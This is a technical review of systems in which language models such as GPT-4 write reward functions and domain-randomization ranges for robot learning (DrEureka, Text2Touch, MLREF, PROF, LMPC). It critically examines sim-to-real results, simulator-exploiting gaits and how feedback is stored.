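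The reply seems right where a decent $F$ is easy to write. In those cases, the LEARN-Opt comparison suggests that giving up $F$ gains nothing and sometimes makes the results much worse. When how the task is done matters, a judge can assess what $F$ leaves out without replacing the parts that can be measured. The Gran Turismo researchers needed limits on collision time and time off the track to evaluate their drivers, partly because some drivers had gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts. They kept those limits out of the search because they wanted to test it without a fitness function. Someone who just wanted a clean driver could apply the same limits in every round and let the model choose among the drivers that pass.

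## DrEureka: moving from the simulator to a real robot

Eureka measures $F$ in the simulator, but a policy meant for a real robot has to perform well on the robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to cover the move to hardware. GPT-4 writes the reward function, as in Eureka, and then decides how the simulator should vary its physics during training.

### Why a high simulated score can mean a bad gait

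According to Ma and colleagues, a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. Simulated motors don't burn out, and small errors in how the simulator models contact with the floor can make a very odd gait work. Eureka's search makes this worse because it tends to drop reward functions that would protect the robot. A torque penalty, for example, usually slows the robot, so a reward function with one tends to score lower on $F$ than the same function without it.

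This happened on the Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. The task was to run forward at 2 metres per second. Plain Eureka produced the reward

$$R = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,|a_t - a_{t-1}| - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $\omega$ the turning speed of the body. It penalises jerky actions and wobbling but has no term for posture. In simulation the robot reached 1.83 m/s, with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

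No one could have predicted the failure on the real robot from $F$, which on this task sums $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ over the episode. A steady 1.83 m/s earns 0.89 per step. Another reward function, described below, produced a policy that reached 1.70 m/s in simulation, a speed that earns only 0.70 per step, but that policy ran on the real robot.

Ma and colleagues argue against adding safety penalties to the finished reward by hand, because someone would have to define each penalty and set its weight without knowing how it interacts with the rest of the reward. If a penalty's weight is too high, the robot may hardly move.

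### Stage one: a safety instruction in the prompt

DrEureka's first stage is Eureka's search with a longer task description. For the Go1, the added text tells GPT-4 that the policy will run in the real world and should be as steady as possible. The torso should stay level and about 0.34 m above the ground, and the legs should move smoothly and keep away from their joint limits. The winning reward function multiplies five factors:

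$$R = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5g} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the torso, $g$ measures how far it tilts, and $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

Because the factors multiply, extra speed can't make up for bad posture. Suppose one gait runs at 1.83 m/s with the torso at only 0.20 m, another runs at 1.70 m/s with the torso at the right height, and both are otherwise perfect. The speed term in Eureka's reward is slightly higher for the low gait, at 0.99 compared with 0.96. The new reward is 0.42 for the low gait and 0.74 for the upright one.

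To test the instruction separately, Ma and colleagues compared the two reward functions without any variation in the physics:

| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.83 | 0 |
| Yes | 1.70 | 1.21 |

The table compares one final reward function of each kind, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would make an otherwise unsuccessful search succeed. But the gait in the first row explains well enough why that reward function failed.

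The instruction changes only what GPT-4 proposes. The search still ranks candidates by $F$, which measures only speed on this task, so a candidate with weaker safety terms can still rank first. A longer search would have more chances to find such a candidate.

Ma and colleagues write that DrEureka works "without human supervision", but this understates how much the prompt contributes. The prompt includes the height of 0.34 m and the ideas of a level torso, smooth movement and joint limits. For a later task, it also includes a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for any torque penalty. A person who knew the robot described much of the content of these rewards in words, and GPT-4 turned that description into code and balanced the terms.

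### What domain randomization has to get right

A safe gait can still fail if the simulated physics are wrong. The simulator has default values for the floor's friction, the robot's mass and the strength of each motor, and the real values differ by unknown amounts. Domain randomization therefore trains the policy in many simulated worlds, drawing each parameter's value from a range. A policy that works in all of them will probably work in the real world too.

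The difficulty is choosing the ranges. If they are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them. If they are too wide, the policy has to learn to handle conditions that it will never meet, and it may learn slowly or not at all. The full problem is to find a reward function $R$ and a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ over simulated physics that achieve

$$\max_{R,\,\mathcal{T}} F_{\text{real}}\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R, \mathcal{T})\big)$$

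where $F_{\text{real}}$ is the score on the robot, while the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ trains only in the simulator. Searching for both at once would be very expensive, so DrEureka settles the reward first and then chooses the ranges.

### Stage two: the reward-aware physics prior

The second stage uses the policy from stage one to find out which physics are survivable. For each parameter, DrEureka does the following:

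1. Set the parameter to a test value and leave all others at their defaults.
2. Run the policy in this altered simulator, without any further training.
3. Check whether it still meets a success criterion.
4. Repeat with other test values, and keep the lowest and highest ones at which the policy succeeded.

The result, called the reward-aware physics prior, is a range for each parameter. It depends on the reward because a different reward would have produced a policy with different tolerances. The procedure takes little compute because it needs no training, and it can test many values in parallel. The test values come from generic intervals such as 0 to 10 or −10 to 10, so nobody has to know the right scale in advance.

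### Stage three: GPT-4 chooses the ranges

GPT-4 then receives a prompt containing the list of parameters with their ranges, a warning that more randomization makes the task harder to learn, and a note that it need not use most of each range. It chooses which parameters to vary and by how much, and gives a reason for each choice. DrEureka samples 16 such configurations and trains policies on each, all with the same reward function.

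One of the configurations for the Go1 includes these choices:

| Parameter | Values tested | Prior | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Bounciness of contacts | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift of the centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 is normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
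| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

For friction, the first policy met the criterion at both ends of the test interval, so the prior was the full interval, 0 to 10, and gave GPT-4 no new information. GPT-4 narrowed it to 0.5 to 5, a range it described as covering surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. During training, the simulator draws its friction values from that range.

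The explanation is sensible, but the numbers are less so. Rubber on dry concrete has a friction coefficient of roughly 1. If the simulator draws values uniformly, 89% of those from GPT-4's range are above 1, compared with 90% for the full range. GPT-4 excluded the slipperiest floors and the most extreme grip but didn't centre the range on ordinary floors.

The prior was much more useful for the centre of mass. A shift of 10 m is far too large for a robot this size, and the first policy tolerated shifts of only up to 10 cm. Without the prior, GPT-4 would have had to guess the scale of this parameter from its name.

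The method has some limitations. It changes one parameter at a time, so it can't detect bad combinations. For example, a policy may cope with half-strength motors, and with 5 kg of extra load, but not with both at once. The method also keeps all values between the lowest and highest successful ones, even those at which the policy failed. And the prior measures which conditions the first policy can handle in simulation, which may have little to do with the conditions the real robot will face.

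### Results on the four-legged robot

Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a 5-metre track in the lab. The human baseline is a reward function and a set of ranges that Margolis and colleagues (2022) designed for the same robot. The lower rows all use DrEureka's reward function and differ only in how the ranges were chosen. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
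|---|---|---|
| Human reward and ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Human ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| The whole prior | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| GPT-4 without the prior | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Random ranges within the prior | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
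| Cross-entropy search within the prior | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 |
| Bayesian optimisation within the prior | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 4.00 |

DrEureka beat the human design, but the two were trained on different tasks. The human baseline learned to follow speed commands over a range that widened during training, and Ma and colleagues then tested it only at 2 m/s. DrEureka's policies were trained for exactly that speed. The baseline can't just be trained at 2 m/s too, because the human reward made little progress in simulation when the target was fixed at that speed. Ma and colleagues say the exact ranking matters less than whether DrEureka can produce a policy that transfers to a real robot at all.

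With the human ranges, the robot moved at 1.35 m/s using DrEureka's reward and 1.32 m/s using the human reward. So most of the gain in speed on the robot seems to come from DrEureka's ranges. The reward's advantage was clearer in simulation, where the policy trained with it learned faster and reached a higher score with the same ranges.

Without the prior, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that Ma and colleagues counted them as 0, and many of them tripped the robot's power protection. The average over all 16 was 0.09 m/s, so the remaining policy must have run at about 1.4 m/s, and the distances imply that it finished the track. GPT-4 can evidently find workable ranges without the prior, but it rarely does. It did no better when given the generic test intervals in place of the prior (0.08 m/s).

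Ma and colleagues also take this failure as a sign that GPT-4 had not memorised the published human ranges, because if it had, it should have been able to recall them without the prior. This is reasonable evidence about the ranges, but not about whether GPT-4 had memorised the reward function.

Policies trained on the whole prior reached 1.43 m/s, while those trained on the ranges GPT-4 chose averaged 1.66 m/s. That difference could be chance, because the standard deviation was 0.45 and the first figure comes from only a few training runs. However, the policies trained on the whole prior also used more torque at the hips on the real robot, which is some physical evidence that the difference is real. GPT-4's ranges had a larger advantage over random ones. A random range for friction might run from 7 to 9, and a policy trained on it would never have practised on a normal floor.

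The last two methods had an advantage over GPT-4 because they learned from trials on the robot. Cross-entropy search tests a few configurations, shifts towards the best of them and samples again. Bayesian optimisation, which URDP uses to tune reward weights, here picks the next configuration to test. Each method was allowed 16 configurations, the same number as DrEureka. But the Go1 has 13 parameters, each with a lower and an upper bound, and 16 noisy trials are very few for setting 26 numbers. GPT-4 already has some knowledge of friction and gravity, which helps a lot when trials are this scarce. DrEureka also took only about 3 hours, compared with 10 and 20 for the other two, because it could train all its policies at once.

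The best policy also ran on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet, matching or beating the human design each time. Ma and colleagues report that it was 34% faster than the human design across several terrains. On the lab track, the table shows a speed advantage of 39% for the best configuration and 26% for the average.

### Turning a cube in a robot hand

The second test used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints. The hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible without dropping it. The policy received only the hand's joint angles and had to infer the cube's motion from them.

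| Method | Rotation (radians) | Time before a fall (s, at most 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward and ranges | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.3 |

DrEureka's best policy turned the cube about one and a half times, while the human design managed about half a turn. (The paper's introduction calls this nearly 300% more, but it is nearly three times as much, or 190% more.) The average across DrEureka's policies was weaker but still ahead of the human design on rotation. Some of these policies dropped the cube, which the human design never did.

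The two reward functions also asked for different things. The human reward stops increasing once the cube turns at 0.25 radians per second, a speed that would give 5 radians in 20 seconds. For a turning speed $\omega_z$ above 0.25, GPT-4's reward gives

$$0.25 + \left(1 - e^{\,0.25 - \omega_z}\right)$$

so doubling the speed to 0.5 raises the reward from 0.25 to 0.47. Ma and colleagues write that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning faster than 0.25, but this formula provides one. The test then measured total rotation. The human reward had given its policy no reason to go beyond 5 radians, so part of the best policy's lead comes from what each policy was trained to do.

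### Walking on a yoga ball

For the third task, the Go1 had to balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball. No human-designed reward or ranges existed for this task. The simulator could only model the ball as a rigid sphere, but the real one is hollow and bouncy. The prompt included a description of this difference and an instruction for GPT-4 to allow for it when choosing the ranges.

One revision during the reward search raised the average task score over training from 116 to 408, although GPT-4's explanation for the change was wrong, as its explanations sometimes were in Eureka. GPT-4's first version gave a bonus of 1 for staying above a threshold height. The second multiplied the bonus by $2e^{x/10}$, where $x$ is the height above the threshold in metres, and GPT-4 explained that the exponential would make the reward smoother. But the exponential is only 1.01 at 10 cm above the threshold,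 and the bonus still jumps from 0 to 2 at the threshold. The revision in effect doubled the bonus, and it also made the penalty on jerky actions five times as large.

In the lab, the real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the policy also had to deal with random pushes and altered physics. A person held the robot by a strap, keeping the strap level so that it gave no upward support. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot kept going for more than four minutes over grass, pavements and wooden bridges, even when someone kicked the ball or let air out of it. There is no baseline, but this task best supports the claim that DrEureka can shorten the work on a new skill.

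### Results from the robot did not go back

In DrEureka, GPT-4 receives feedback only from the simulator. It gets training records while it writes the reward, and tolerances measured in simulation when it chooses the randomization ranges. DrEureka has no step that returns results from the real robot to GPT-4, so GPT-4 could not have responded even if every policy had fallen over.

People used the robot's results to find out which of the 16 configurations was best, so the 1.83 m/s is the highest of 16 results from the same test used to choose the configuration. Someone who picked a configuration without testing should expect a speed closer to 1.66 m/s on the Go1, and on the hand might get one that drops the cube.

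It is hard to choose among the policies using their simulated scores, because each policy trains on its own ranges and a high score may only mean that those ranges were easy. Scoring all the policies in the same set of simulated worlds would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which worlds resemble reality, which was the original problem. Ma and colleagues list the lack of a selection method among DrEureka's limitations and suggest adjusting the ranges with feedback from the robot. Later systems with coding agents do use feedback from real trials.

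### Touch sensing on a real hand

DrEureka changed the reward and the ranges together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed only the reward. They took an existing human-designed system for rotating objects in a four-fingered Allegro Hand with touch sensors in its fingertips, replaced its reward function with a generated one, and kept the rest of the process for moving to hardware unchanged.

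The hand has to hold an object clear of the palm and rotate it about three axes, with the palm facing up or down. A teacher policy trains in simulation with exact information about the object's position and speed. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only touch and joint readings, which are all the real hand can provide. The student ran on the real hand with ten household objects, without further tuning.

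With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models tested here produced a reward that led to more than 0.2 rotations per episode. The environment has more than 70 variables, and the models kept using wrong names or types until Field and colleagues listed every variable in the prompt. The fixed bonus for success was a bigger problem, because it stays the same whatever the scale of the generated reward. A bonus of 1 makes no difference if the generated terms add up to 500 in an episode, but outweighs them if they add up to 0.1. Field and colleagues let the model scale the bonus, and a penalty for dropping the object, inside its own code. With both changes, the best reward from each model led to more than five rotations per episode.

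In simulation, the best generated reward gave 5.48 rotations per episode, compared with 4.92 for the human reward. Its episodes were shorter, at 24.1 seconds against 27.2, so the hand turned the object faster but lost it sooner. Field and colleagues report that the real hand turned objects faster and more stably with the generated rewards than with the human one. The generated reward code is also shorter, with 24 lines and 7 variables compared with 111 and 66.

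A full training run on this task takes 8 billion steps, which would have made it impractical to train every candidate in full during a search. Field and colleagues instead trained each candidate for 150 million steps, under 2% of a full run, and fully trained only the best ones. This method assumes that early progress predicts the final result, so it would discard a candidate that improved slowly at first but would have ended up best.

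### Checking a reward against recordings

Before training a policy, CARD checks whether a reward function scores stored successes above stored failures. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) runs a similar check on recordings of a real mobile robot that people steered through tasks such as picking up a cube or lifting a pot. This check uses the average reward per time step. Rewards written with the paper's method ranked the recordings with an accuracy (AUC) of about 96.5%, compared with 53.9% for rewards from a language model without the method and 50% for guessing.

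This is a safe way to catch a useless reward, and errors in the simulator don't affect it. But it involves no trained policy, so it doesn't test transfer. Like CARD's check, it can also miss a loophole that doesn't appear in any recording. For example, someone steering a robot is unlikely to try the dragging gait that plain Eureka found on the Go1.

### Humanoids: which results left the simulator

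Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDE*, used a loop very close to Eureka's to train a humanoid to sprint, and report scores around 250% better than Eureka's. They ran all their experiments in the IsaacGym simulator. They describe the method as free of task-specific prompts, but their published prompt specifies a running style like Usain Bolt's, joint angles, a forward lean of 20 to 25 degrees and steps of 2.5 to 3 metres. Given the Go1's dragging gait, a fast sprint in simulation is weak evidence of what a real humanoid would do.

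In *AURA*, Zhu, Tanaka and Hong (2025) tested policies on a real humanoid robot 0.6 m tall. Several language model agents plan a curriculum of training stages and write the reward function, randomization ranges and training settings for each stage. The trained policies ran on the robot without adjustment, and it walked outdoors and coped with a 50 mm step. These tests were qualitative. The quantitative comparisons, including survival scores four times those of a human-designed baseline, come from simulations with disturbances the language models had not seen.

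Unlike DrEureka, AURA can make some use of what happens after deployment. It stores the user's evaluation of each policy in a database, along with the reward code and ranges used to train that policy, and its agents search this database when they plan a later run. Zhu and colleagues found that removing the database cut the share of training plans that would run from 99% to 38%. Because that result measures only whether the code is valid, it doesn't show how much the users' evaluations helped.

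*InterEvolve* takes a different route to the hardware, which avoids training a policy for each reward. Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, start with a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid that has already learned to move and handle boxes from recordings of people. The controller accepts a vector $z$ as an instruction, and a formula turns any reward function $r$ into such a vector:

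$$z \propto \sum_n w_n\, r(s_n)\, B(s_n), \qquad w_n \propto e^{\beta r(s_n)}$$

The $s_n$ are tens of thousands of situations stored from the controller's training, and $B(s_n)$ is a vector the model has learned for each. The reward code scores every stored situation, and the high-scoring ones dominate the sum. This takes about a millisecond, whereas Eureka would need a whole training run. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the high-scoring situations dominate. On a task that allows only the feet to touch the box, success was 0% with $\beta = 0$, because ordinary movements outweighed the rare kicks. It rose to 59% at $\beta = 10$ and fell to 28% at $\beta = 30$, where only about three situations had significant weight.

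A language model writes the reward as a sequence of stages, such as approaching a box, gripping it and carrying it. A numerical optimiser tunes the constants, and the model revises the stages based on where simulated attempts failed. Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 86.5% across eight kinds of simulated task. A human-written program with tuned constants reached 18.0%, and the language model's first attempt, also tuned, reached 34.6%.

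The programs are sensitive to the object, even in the simulator. The program for pushing a box to a mark succeeded every time with the large box it was developed on, but never with three other boxes until people adapted it to each one. The average success rate over all eight tasks fell from 86.5% to between 36% and 59% with the other boxes.

Xu and colleagues ran two tasks on a real G1, kicking a box and pushing one, with the robot locating the box through its own camera. These runs show that generated rewards can direct a controller that already works on hardware. They don't test whether training on a generated reward transfers, because the controller never trained on one. On the robot, Xu and colleagues replay the sequence of instructions $z$ recorded from a simulated attempt, one per control step, instead of running the reward program. The controller reacts to the real position of the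 box during the replay. If the real box slides further than the simulated one did, the controller can adjust its movements, but it still moves on to the next stage at the time set by the recording.

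## What the feedback changes: the prompt, the model's weights or the simulator

In DrEureka, GPT-4 received feedback from the simulator and none from the robot. What such feedback changes depends on where the system stores it. In symbols, one step of the outer loop looks like this:

$$R_{k+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x,\, L,\, R_k,\, y_k)$$

A language model with weights $\theta$ writes the next reward function $R_{k+1}$. Its prompt contains the task description $x$, entries from a library $L$ if the system keeps one, the current reward function $R_k$, and the record $y_k$ of training a policy on $R_k$ in a simulator with transition function $T$.

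In Eureka, only $R_k$ and $y_k$ change between rounds. The weights and the simulator stay fixed, and there is no library. Eureka therefore updates GPT-4's picture of the world only if that picture includes the prompt as well as what the weights encode. Even then, each round changes about a page of text, and the change is lost when the search ends. Other systems store feedback in a library, in the weights or in the simulator, where it can last longer.

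### A penalty that is always zero

The same training result can have different effects in these four places. Suppose a 12 kg running robot earns reward for speed and loses some whenever a foot lands with a force above 400 newtons. After training, the recorded penalty is 0.00 at every checkpoint. The robot may be landing gently, the threshold may be too high, or the simulated floor may be too soft.

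A rough model shows how the floor could be the cause. If a mass $m$ lands at speed $v$ on a spring of stiffness $\kappa$, conservation of energy gives a peak force of

$$P = mg + \sqrt{(mg)^2 + \kappa m v^2}$$

If the robot never lands faster than 0.5 m/s and the simulated stiffness is 10,000 N/m, the force peaks at 327 N and the penalty stays at zero. On a real floor ten times as stiff, the same landing produces 678 N. This example assumes that the penalty is sensible and stays at zero because the simulated forces are too low.

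### Feedback in the prompt

In Eureka, the reward reflection gives GPT-4 the zeros, along with the standing advice to rescale, rewrite or remove any component that hardly changes. The Eureka baseline in *RDA*, which uses GPT-5, likewise gives the model the mean, minimum and maximum of each component, all zero here. These numbers would be the same whether the robot was gentle or the floor was soft.

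If GPT-4 removes the penalty, the search can't detect the mistake. The penalty was zero at every step of that run, so removing it wouldn't have changed the total reward and doesn't lower $F$. GPT-4 may also never receive the zeros, because Eureka passes on only the record of each round's best program.

When the search ends, the final reward function and the policy remain. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the language model in such systems revises code, but the product is the weights of the trained policy. This is still true with a newer language model. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra, in which the reward code and feedback carry over from the first round to the second, while every policy starts from scratch.

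A system can also put feedback in the prompt without training any policies. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, write reward functions for offline imitation learning, where a policy has to learn from recordings alone. The full name of their method includes "preference optimization", a term that usually refers to fine-tuning, but the language model's weights stay frozen. PROF starts with one recording of an expert and a large set of recordings of unknown quality. It also makes copies of the expert recording with random noise added. Each candidate reward function then gets the score

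$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of recordings with return} \le \lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of noisy copies with return} < \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the expert's return plus a small tolerance. If 90% of the recordings and 80% of the noisy copies fall below $\lambda$, the score is 0.85. The language model compares the highest-scoring program with the lowest-scoring one, explains in words why one is better, turns the explanation into suggestions and rewrites the code. Sun and colleagues call these suggestions text gradients. They report that policies trained on the resulting rewards matched or beat recent methods on many datasets in D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning.

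If no recording contains a landing above 400 N, the landing penalty adds zero to every return and doesn't affect PROF's score. But the noise also affects the observations, so a noisy copy may contain a false reading of 420 N. The penalty would then lower that copy's return and could raise the program's score for a reason unrelated to landings.

The tolerance also lets a reward function improve its score by adding a constant bonus to every step. With a tolerance of 5% and an expert return of 100, $\lambda$ is 105, and a recording that returns 110 counts against the reward function. If each recording has 1,000 steps and the reward function adds a bonus of 1 per step, the returns become 1,100 and 1,110, $\lambda$ becomes 1,155, and the same recording counts in the reward function's favour. With recordings of equal length, even a reward that is always 1 would get a perfect score. A language model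 is unlikely to propose a constant reward, but rewards for walking commonly include a bonus for staying upright.

### Does the model learn physics from the prompt?

Even though the model's weights are frozen, it is unclear what happens while it processes the prompt. Its internal activations might come to represent a soft floor, or it might simply have learned from other code that a constant term needs rescaling. Either could lead to the same edit.

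Some experiments on programs that control robots directly bear on this. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents for robots, describe a study by Aphale and Singh (2026) of 252 programs that had failed in simulation. A small code model with 7 billion parameters could try again up to five times:

| What the model received before retrying | Programs recovered |
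|---|---|
| Nothing new, only another attempt | 68.3% |
| Advice for the failure that had occurred | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure | 86.1% |

Advice helped even when it addressed the wrong failure. Better code after feedback therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used what the feedback reported. The advice came from fixed templates and the model was small, so a larger model given a detailed training record might behave differently.

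In another study that Li and colleagues describe, the success of revised programs depended on the content of the feedback. Programs succeeded on new layouts 15.3% of the time when revised from basic reports of the outcome, 45.8% when revised from numerical reports of the robot's and objects' states, and 54.2% when revised from video and joint trajectories. The study covered four tasks, with one development session for each kind of feedback on each task. In a third study, Claude Opus 5 achieved 40% success when reports gave positions relative to the objects and 30% when they described the same scene in fixed world coordinates. A model with a complete internal picture of the scene should be able to convert between the two, so the gap suggests that the model depends partly on getting numbers it can put straight into code.

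The experiments on Eureka and MLREF, a newer system with a library, score only the trained policies, so they can't show whether the language model represents the simulator's physics internally. A more direct test would be to give the model landing speeds and forces from one simulator and ask it to predict the force of a landing at 1 m/s, without asking it to write a reward. The spring formula gives 484 N for the soft floor and about 1,220 N for the stiff one, so a model that had inferred the stiffness should give very different answers for the two floors. With an open model, researchers could also look for a representation of the stiffness in its activations.

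### A library of reward components

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep a library of reward components, which they call modules. Each module has a name, a written purpose and its own code. In every round, the language model writes three edited versions of the library by adding, deleting, modifying or rewriting modules. MLREF builds one reward function from each version, as a weighted sum of selected modules, and trains a policy on it. It then updates the library as follows:

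1. Discard any version whose policy scored below the best result so far by more than a set margin.
2. Combine the modules from the remaining versions. If two have the same name, keep the one from the version that performed better.
3. If no version remains, go back to the previous library and tell the language model what failed.

MLREF sets each module's weight from two kinds of credit: the language model's judgement of the module's importance, and the correlation between the module's reward and the policy's performance during training. It keeps a moving average of each credit across rounds, so that one unusual run doesn't determine a module's weight.

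The landing penalty is always zero, so its correlation with performance is undefined: the formula divides by the standard deviation of each series, which is zero for a series of zeros. The code has to substitute a value, and 0 is the obvious choice. Suppose the penalty is given 0 and two other modules have correlations of 0.8 and −0.5. MLREF turns correlations into shares with a softmax, and at a temperature of 0.5 the module at 0.8 gets 78%, the penalty 16% and the module at −0.5 gets 6%. The penalty ranks above the module with the negative correlation, and the credit that the language model itself assigns may raise it further. MLREF also gives a bonus to modules that it has seldom used. The penalty is therefore more likely to survive than in Eureka. Keeping it is the better outcome here, although nothing in the library records that the floor is too soft.

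Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with RF-Agent and Eureka on 17 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model and about 80 policy trainings per task for each method. On seven IsaacGym tasks, MLREF's average human-normalised score was 3.29, compared with 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On ten two-handed tasks, its average score was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for RF-Agent and 0.66 for Eureka. But MLREF scored highest on only six of the 17 tasks, while Eureka scored highest on eight. Much of MLREF's lead on the IsaacGym tasks comes from the cabinet task, which also inflated the averages in earlier comparisons.

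The evidence that the library itself helps is thin. Without it, MLREF kept 73.2% of its full score on average over three tasks:

| Task | Full MLREF | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Running ant | 12.47 | 11.51 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.313 | 0.085 |
| Opening a bottle | 0.987 | 0.988 |

Most of the drop in score comes from stacking blocks, where the full system's standard deviation was 0.244. Replacing the language model with GPT-4o caused a larger drop, to 40.9% of the full system's score.

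MLREF keeps its library between revisions but starts each task with an empty one. Li and colleagues describe a system that uses training runs on earlier tasks to build a causal model linking reward components to physical variables, then reuses that model on new tasks. Such a memory can save training, but it can also carry mistakes forward. If it stored the conclusion that landing penalties have no effect, an error caused by one soft floor would affect the rewards for the next robot. Larger libraries are not always better, either. When a coding agent's library of robot skills grew from 50 source tasks to 90, the agent's success rate on a stove task fell from 0.68 to 0.26.

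### Training the model that writes the reward

Changing $\theta$ would make the feedback part of the language model. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes a method, LMPC, that does this with feedback from people. A person types an instruction, the model writes reward code for a robot, the person comments on the result, and the exchange continues until the person marks it as a success or gives up. LMPC then fine-tunes the model on these sessions to predict the rest of a session from the part so far:

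$$\max_\theta \sum_{\text{sessions}} \sum_t \log p_\theta(\text{rest of session} \mid \text{session up to turn } t)$$

The new weights are kept for later tasks and users. But the model learns from people's comments and their judgments of whether a session succeeded, and the objective includes no training record or fitness score. If someone watching the robot on the soft floor marks the session as a success, the model learns to reproduce sessions like it, including the useless 400 N threshold.

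As of October 2026, no group appears to have published a system that trains a reward-writing model by reinforcement learning on the fitness of the resulting policies. The method would be straightforward to set up. *CALM* (2025), which trains a language model while it searches for better heuristics, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Applied to rewards, GRPO would sample a group of reward functions for one prompt, train a policy on each, and give reward function $i$ the advantage

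$$A_i = \frac{F_i - \text{mean}(F)}{\text{std}(F)}$$

It would then make the reward functions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For four reward functions with fitness scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the advantages are about −0.9, −0.4, −0.4 and 1.7.

Every token of a program gets the same advantage. If the best of the four programs happens to contain the silent landing penalty, the update makes the penalty more likely in future programs, although it contributed nothing. Over many groups these chance effects should average out, and the model would learn no preference about including the penalty.

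The time needed to test reward functions is a serious obstacle to updating the model's weights. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on the results of running its own ideas for improving machine-learning code, with groups of 128 or 256 ideas to keep training stable. The RF-Agent experiments took about nine hours for 80 policy trainings. At that pace, a single update using a group of 256 reward functions would take about 29 hours.

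The benefit is uncertain too. In that experiment, the average score of the ideas rose during training, but the highest score did not. A Eureka-style search keeps only its best candidate, so a better average would help little unless it also let the search use fewer candidates. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning did improve the best machine designs a model produced, which a physics simulator scored on measures such as distance travelled. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) also found that updating a small model's weights could work better than prompting a much larger one. Both results concern other kinds of programs, which can be scored without training a robot policy for every attempt.

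### Correcting the simulator

Feedback can also change $T$. The usual way is to record what the real robot does, repeat the same actions in simulation, and choose the physical parameters $\phi$ that bring the two closest together:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_t \lVert s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\phi) \rVert^2$$

In the landing example, a force sensor on the robot reads 678 N. With the mass and landing speed known, the spring formula can be solved for the stiffness:

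$$\kappa = \frac{P\,(P - 2mg)}{m v^2} \approx 100{,}000 \text{ N/m}$$

In the corrected simulator, the same landing exceeds the threshold by 278 N, so the penalty becomes active even though nobody has edited the reward function. The correction also applies to every later reward function, whichever language model writes it. But a single landing is weak evidence for the correction, because if the assumed mass were wrong, some other stiffness would still reproduce the reading. Only landings at different speeds would reveal the error.

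If a simulator's code never calculates the landing force, adjusting its parameters can't fix the omission. The code itself has to change, and a language model can change it by writing a code world model, which is a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The language model compares the program's predictions with recorded transitions and revises the code where they differ. DrEureka corrects neither the simulator's parameters nor its code, because its physics prior comes only from simulated runs.

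Writing a whole simulator from recordings is still hard. In Video2World, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, coding agents watch a video and write a simulator of the scene and the behaviour in it. The best agent succeeded on 25.5% of the tasks, compared with 58.8% for a reference built with human help and extra information. The agent that reproduced shapes most accurately did not complete the most tasks, so a simulator that looks right can still behave wrongly.

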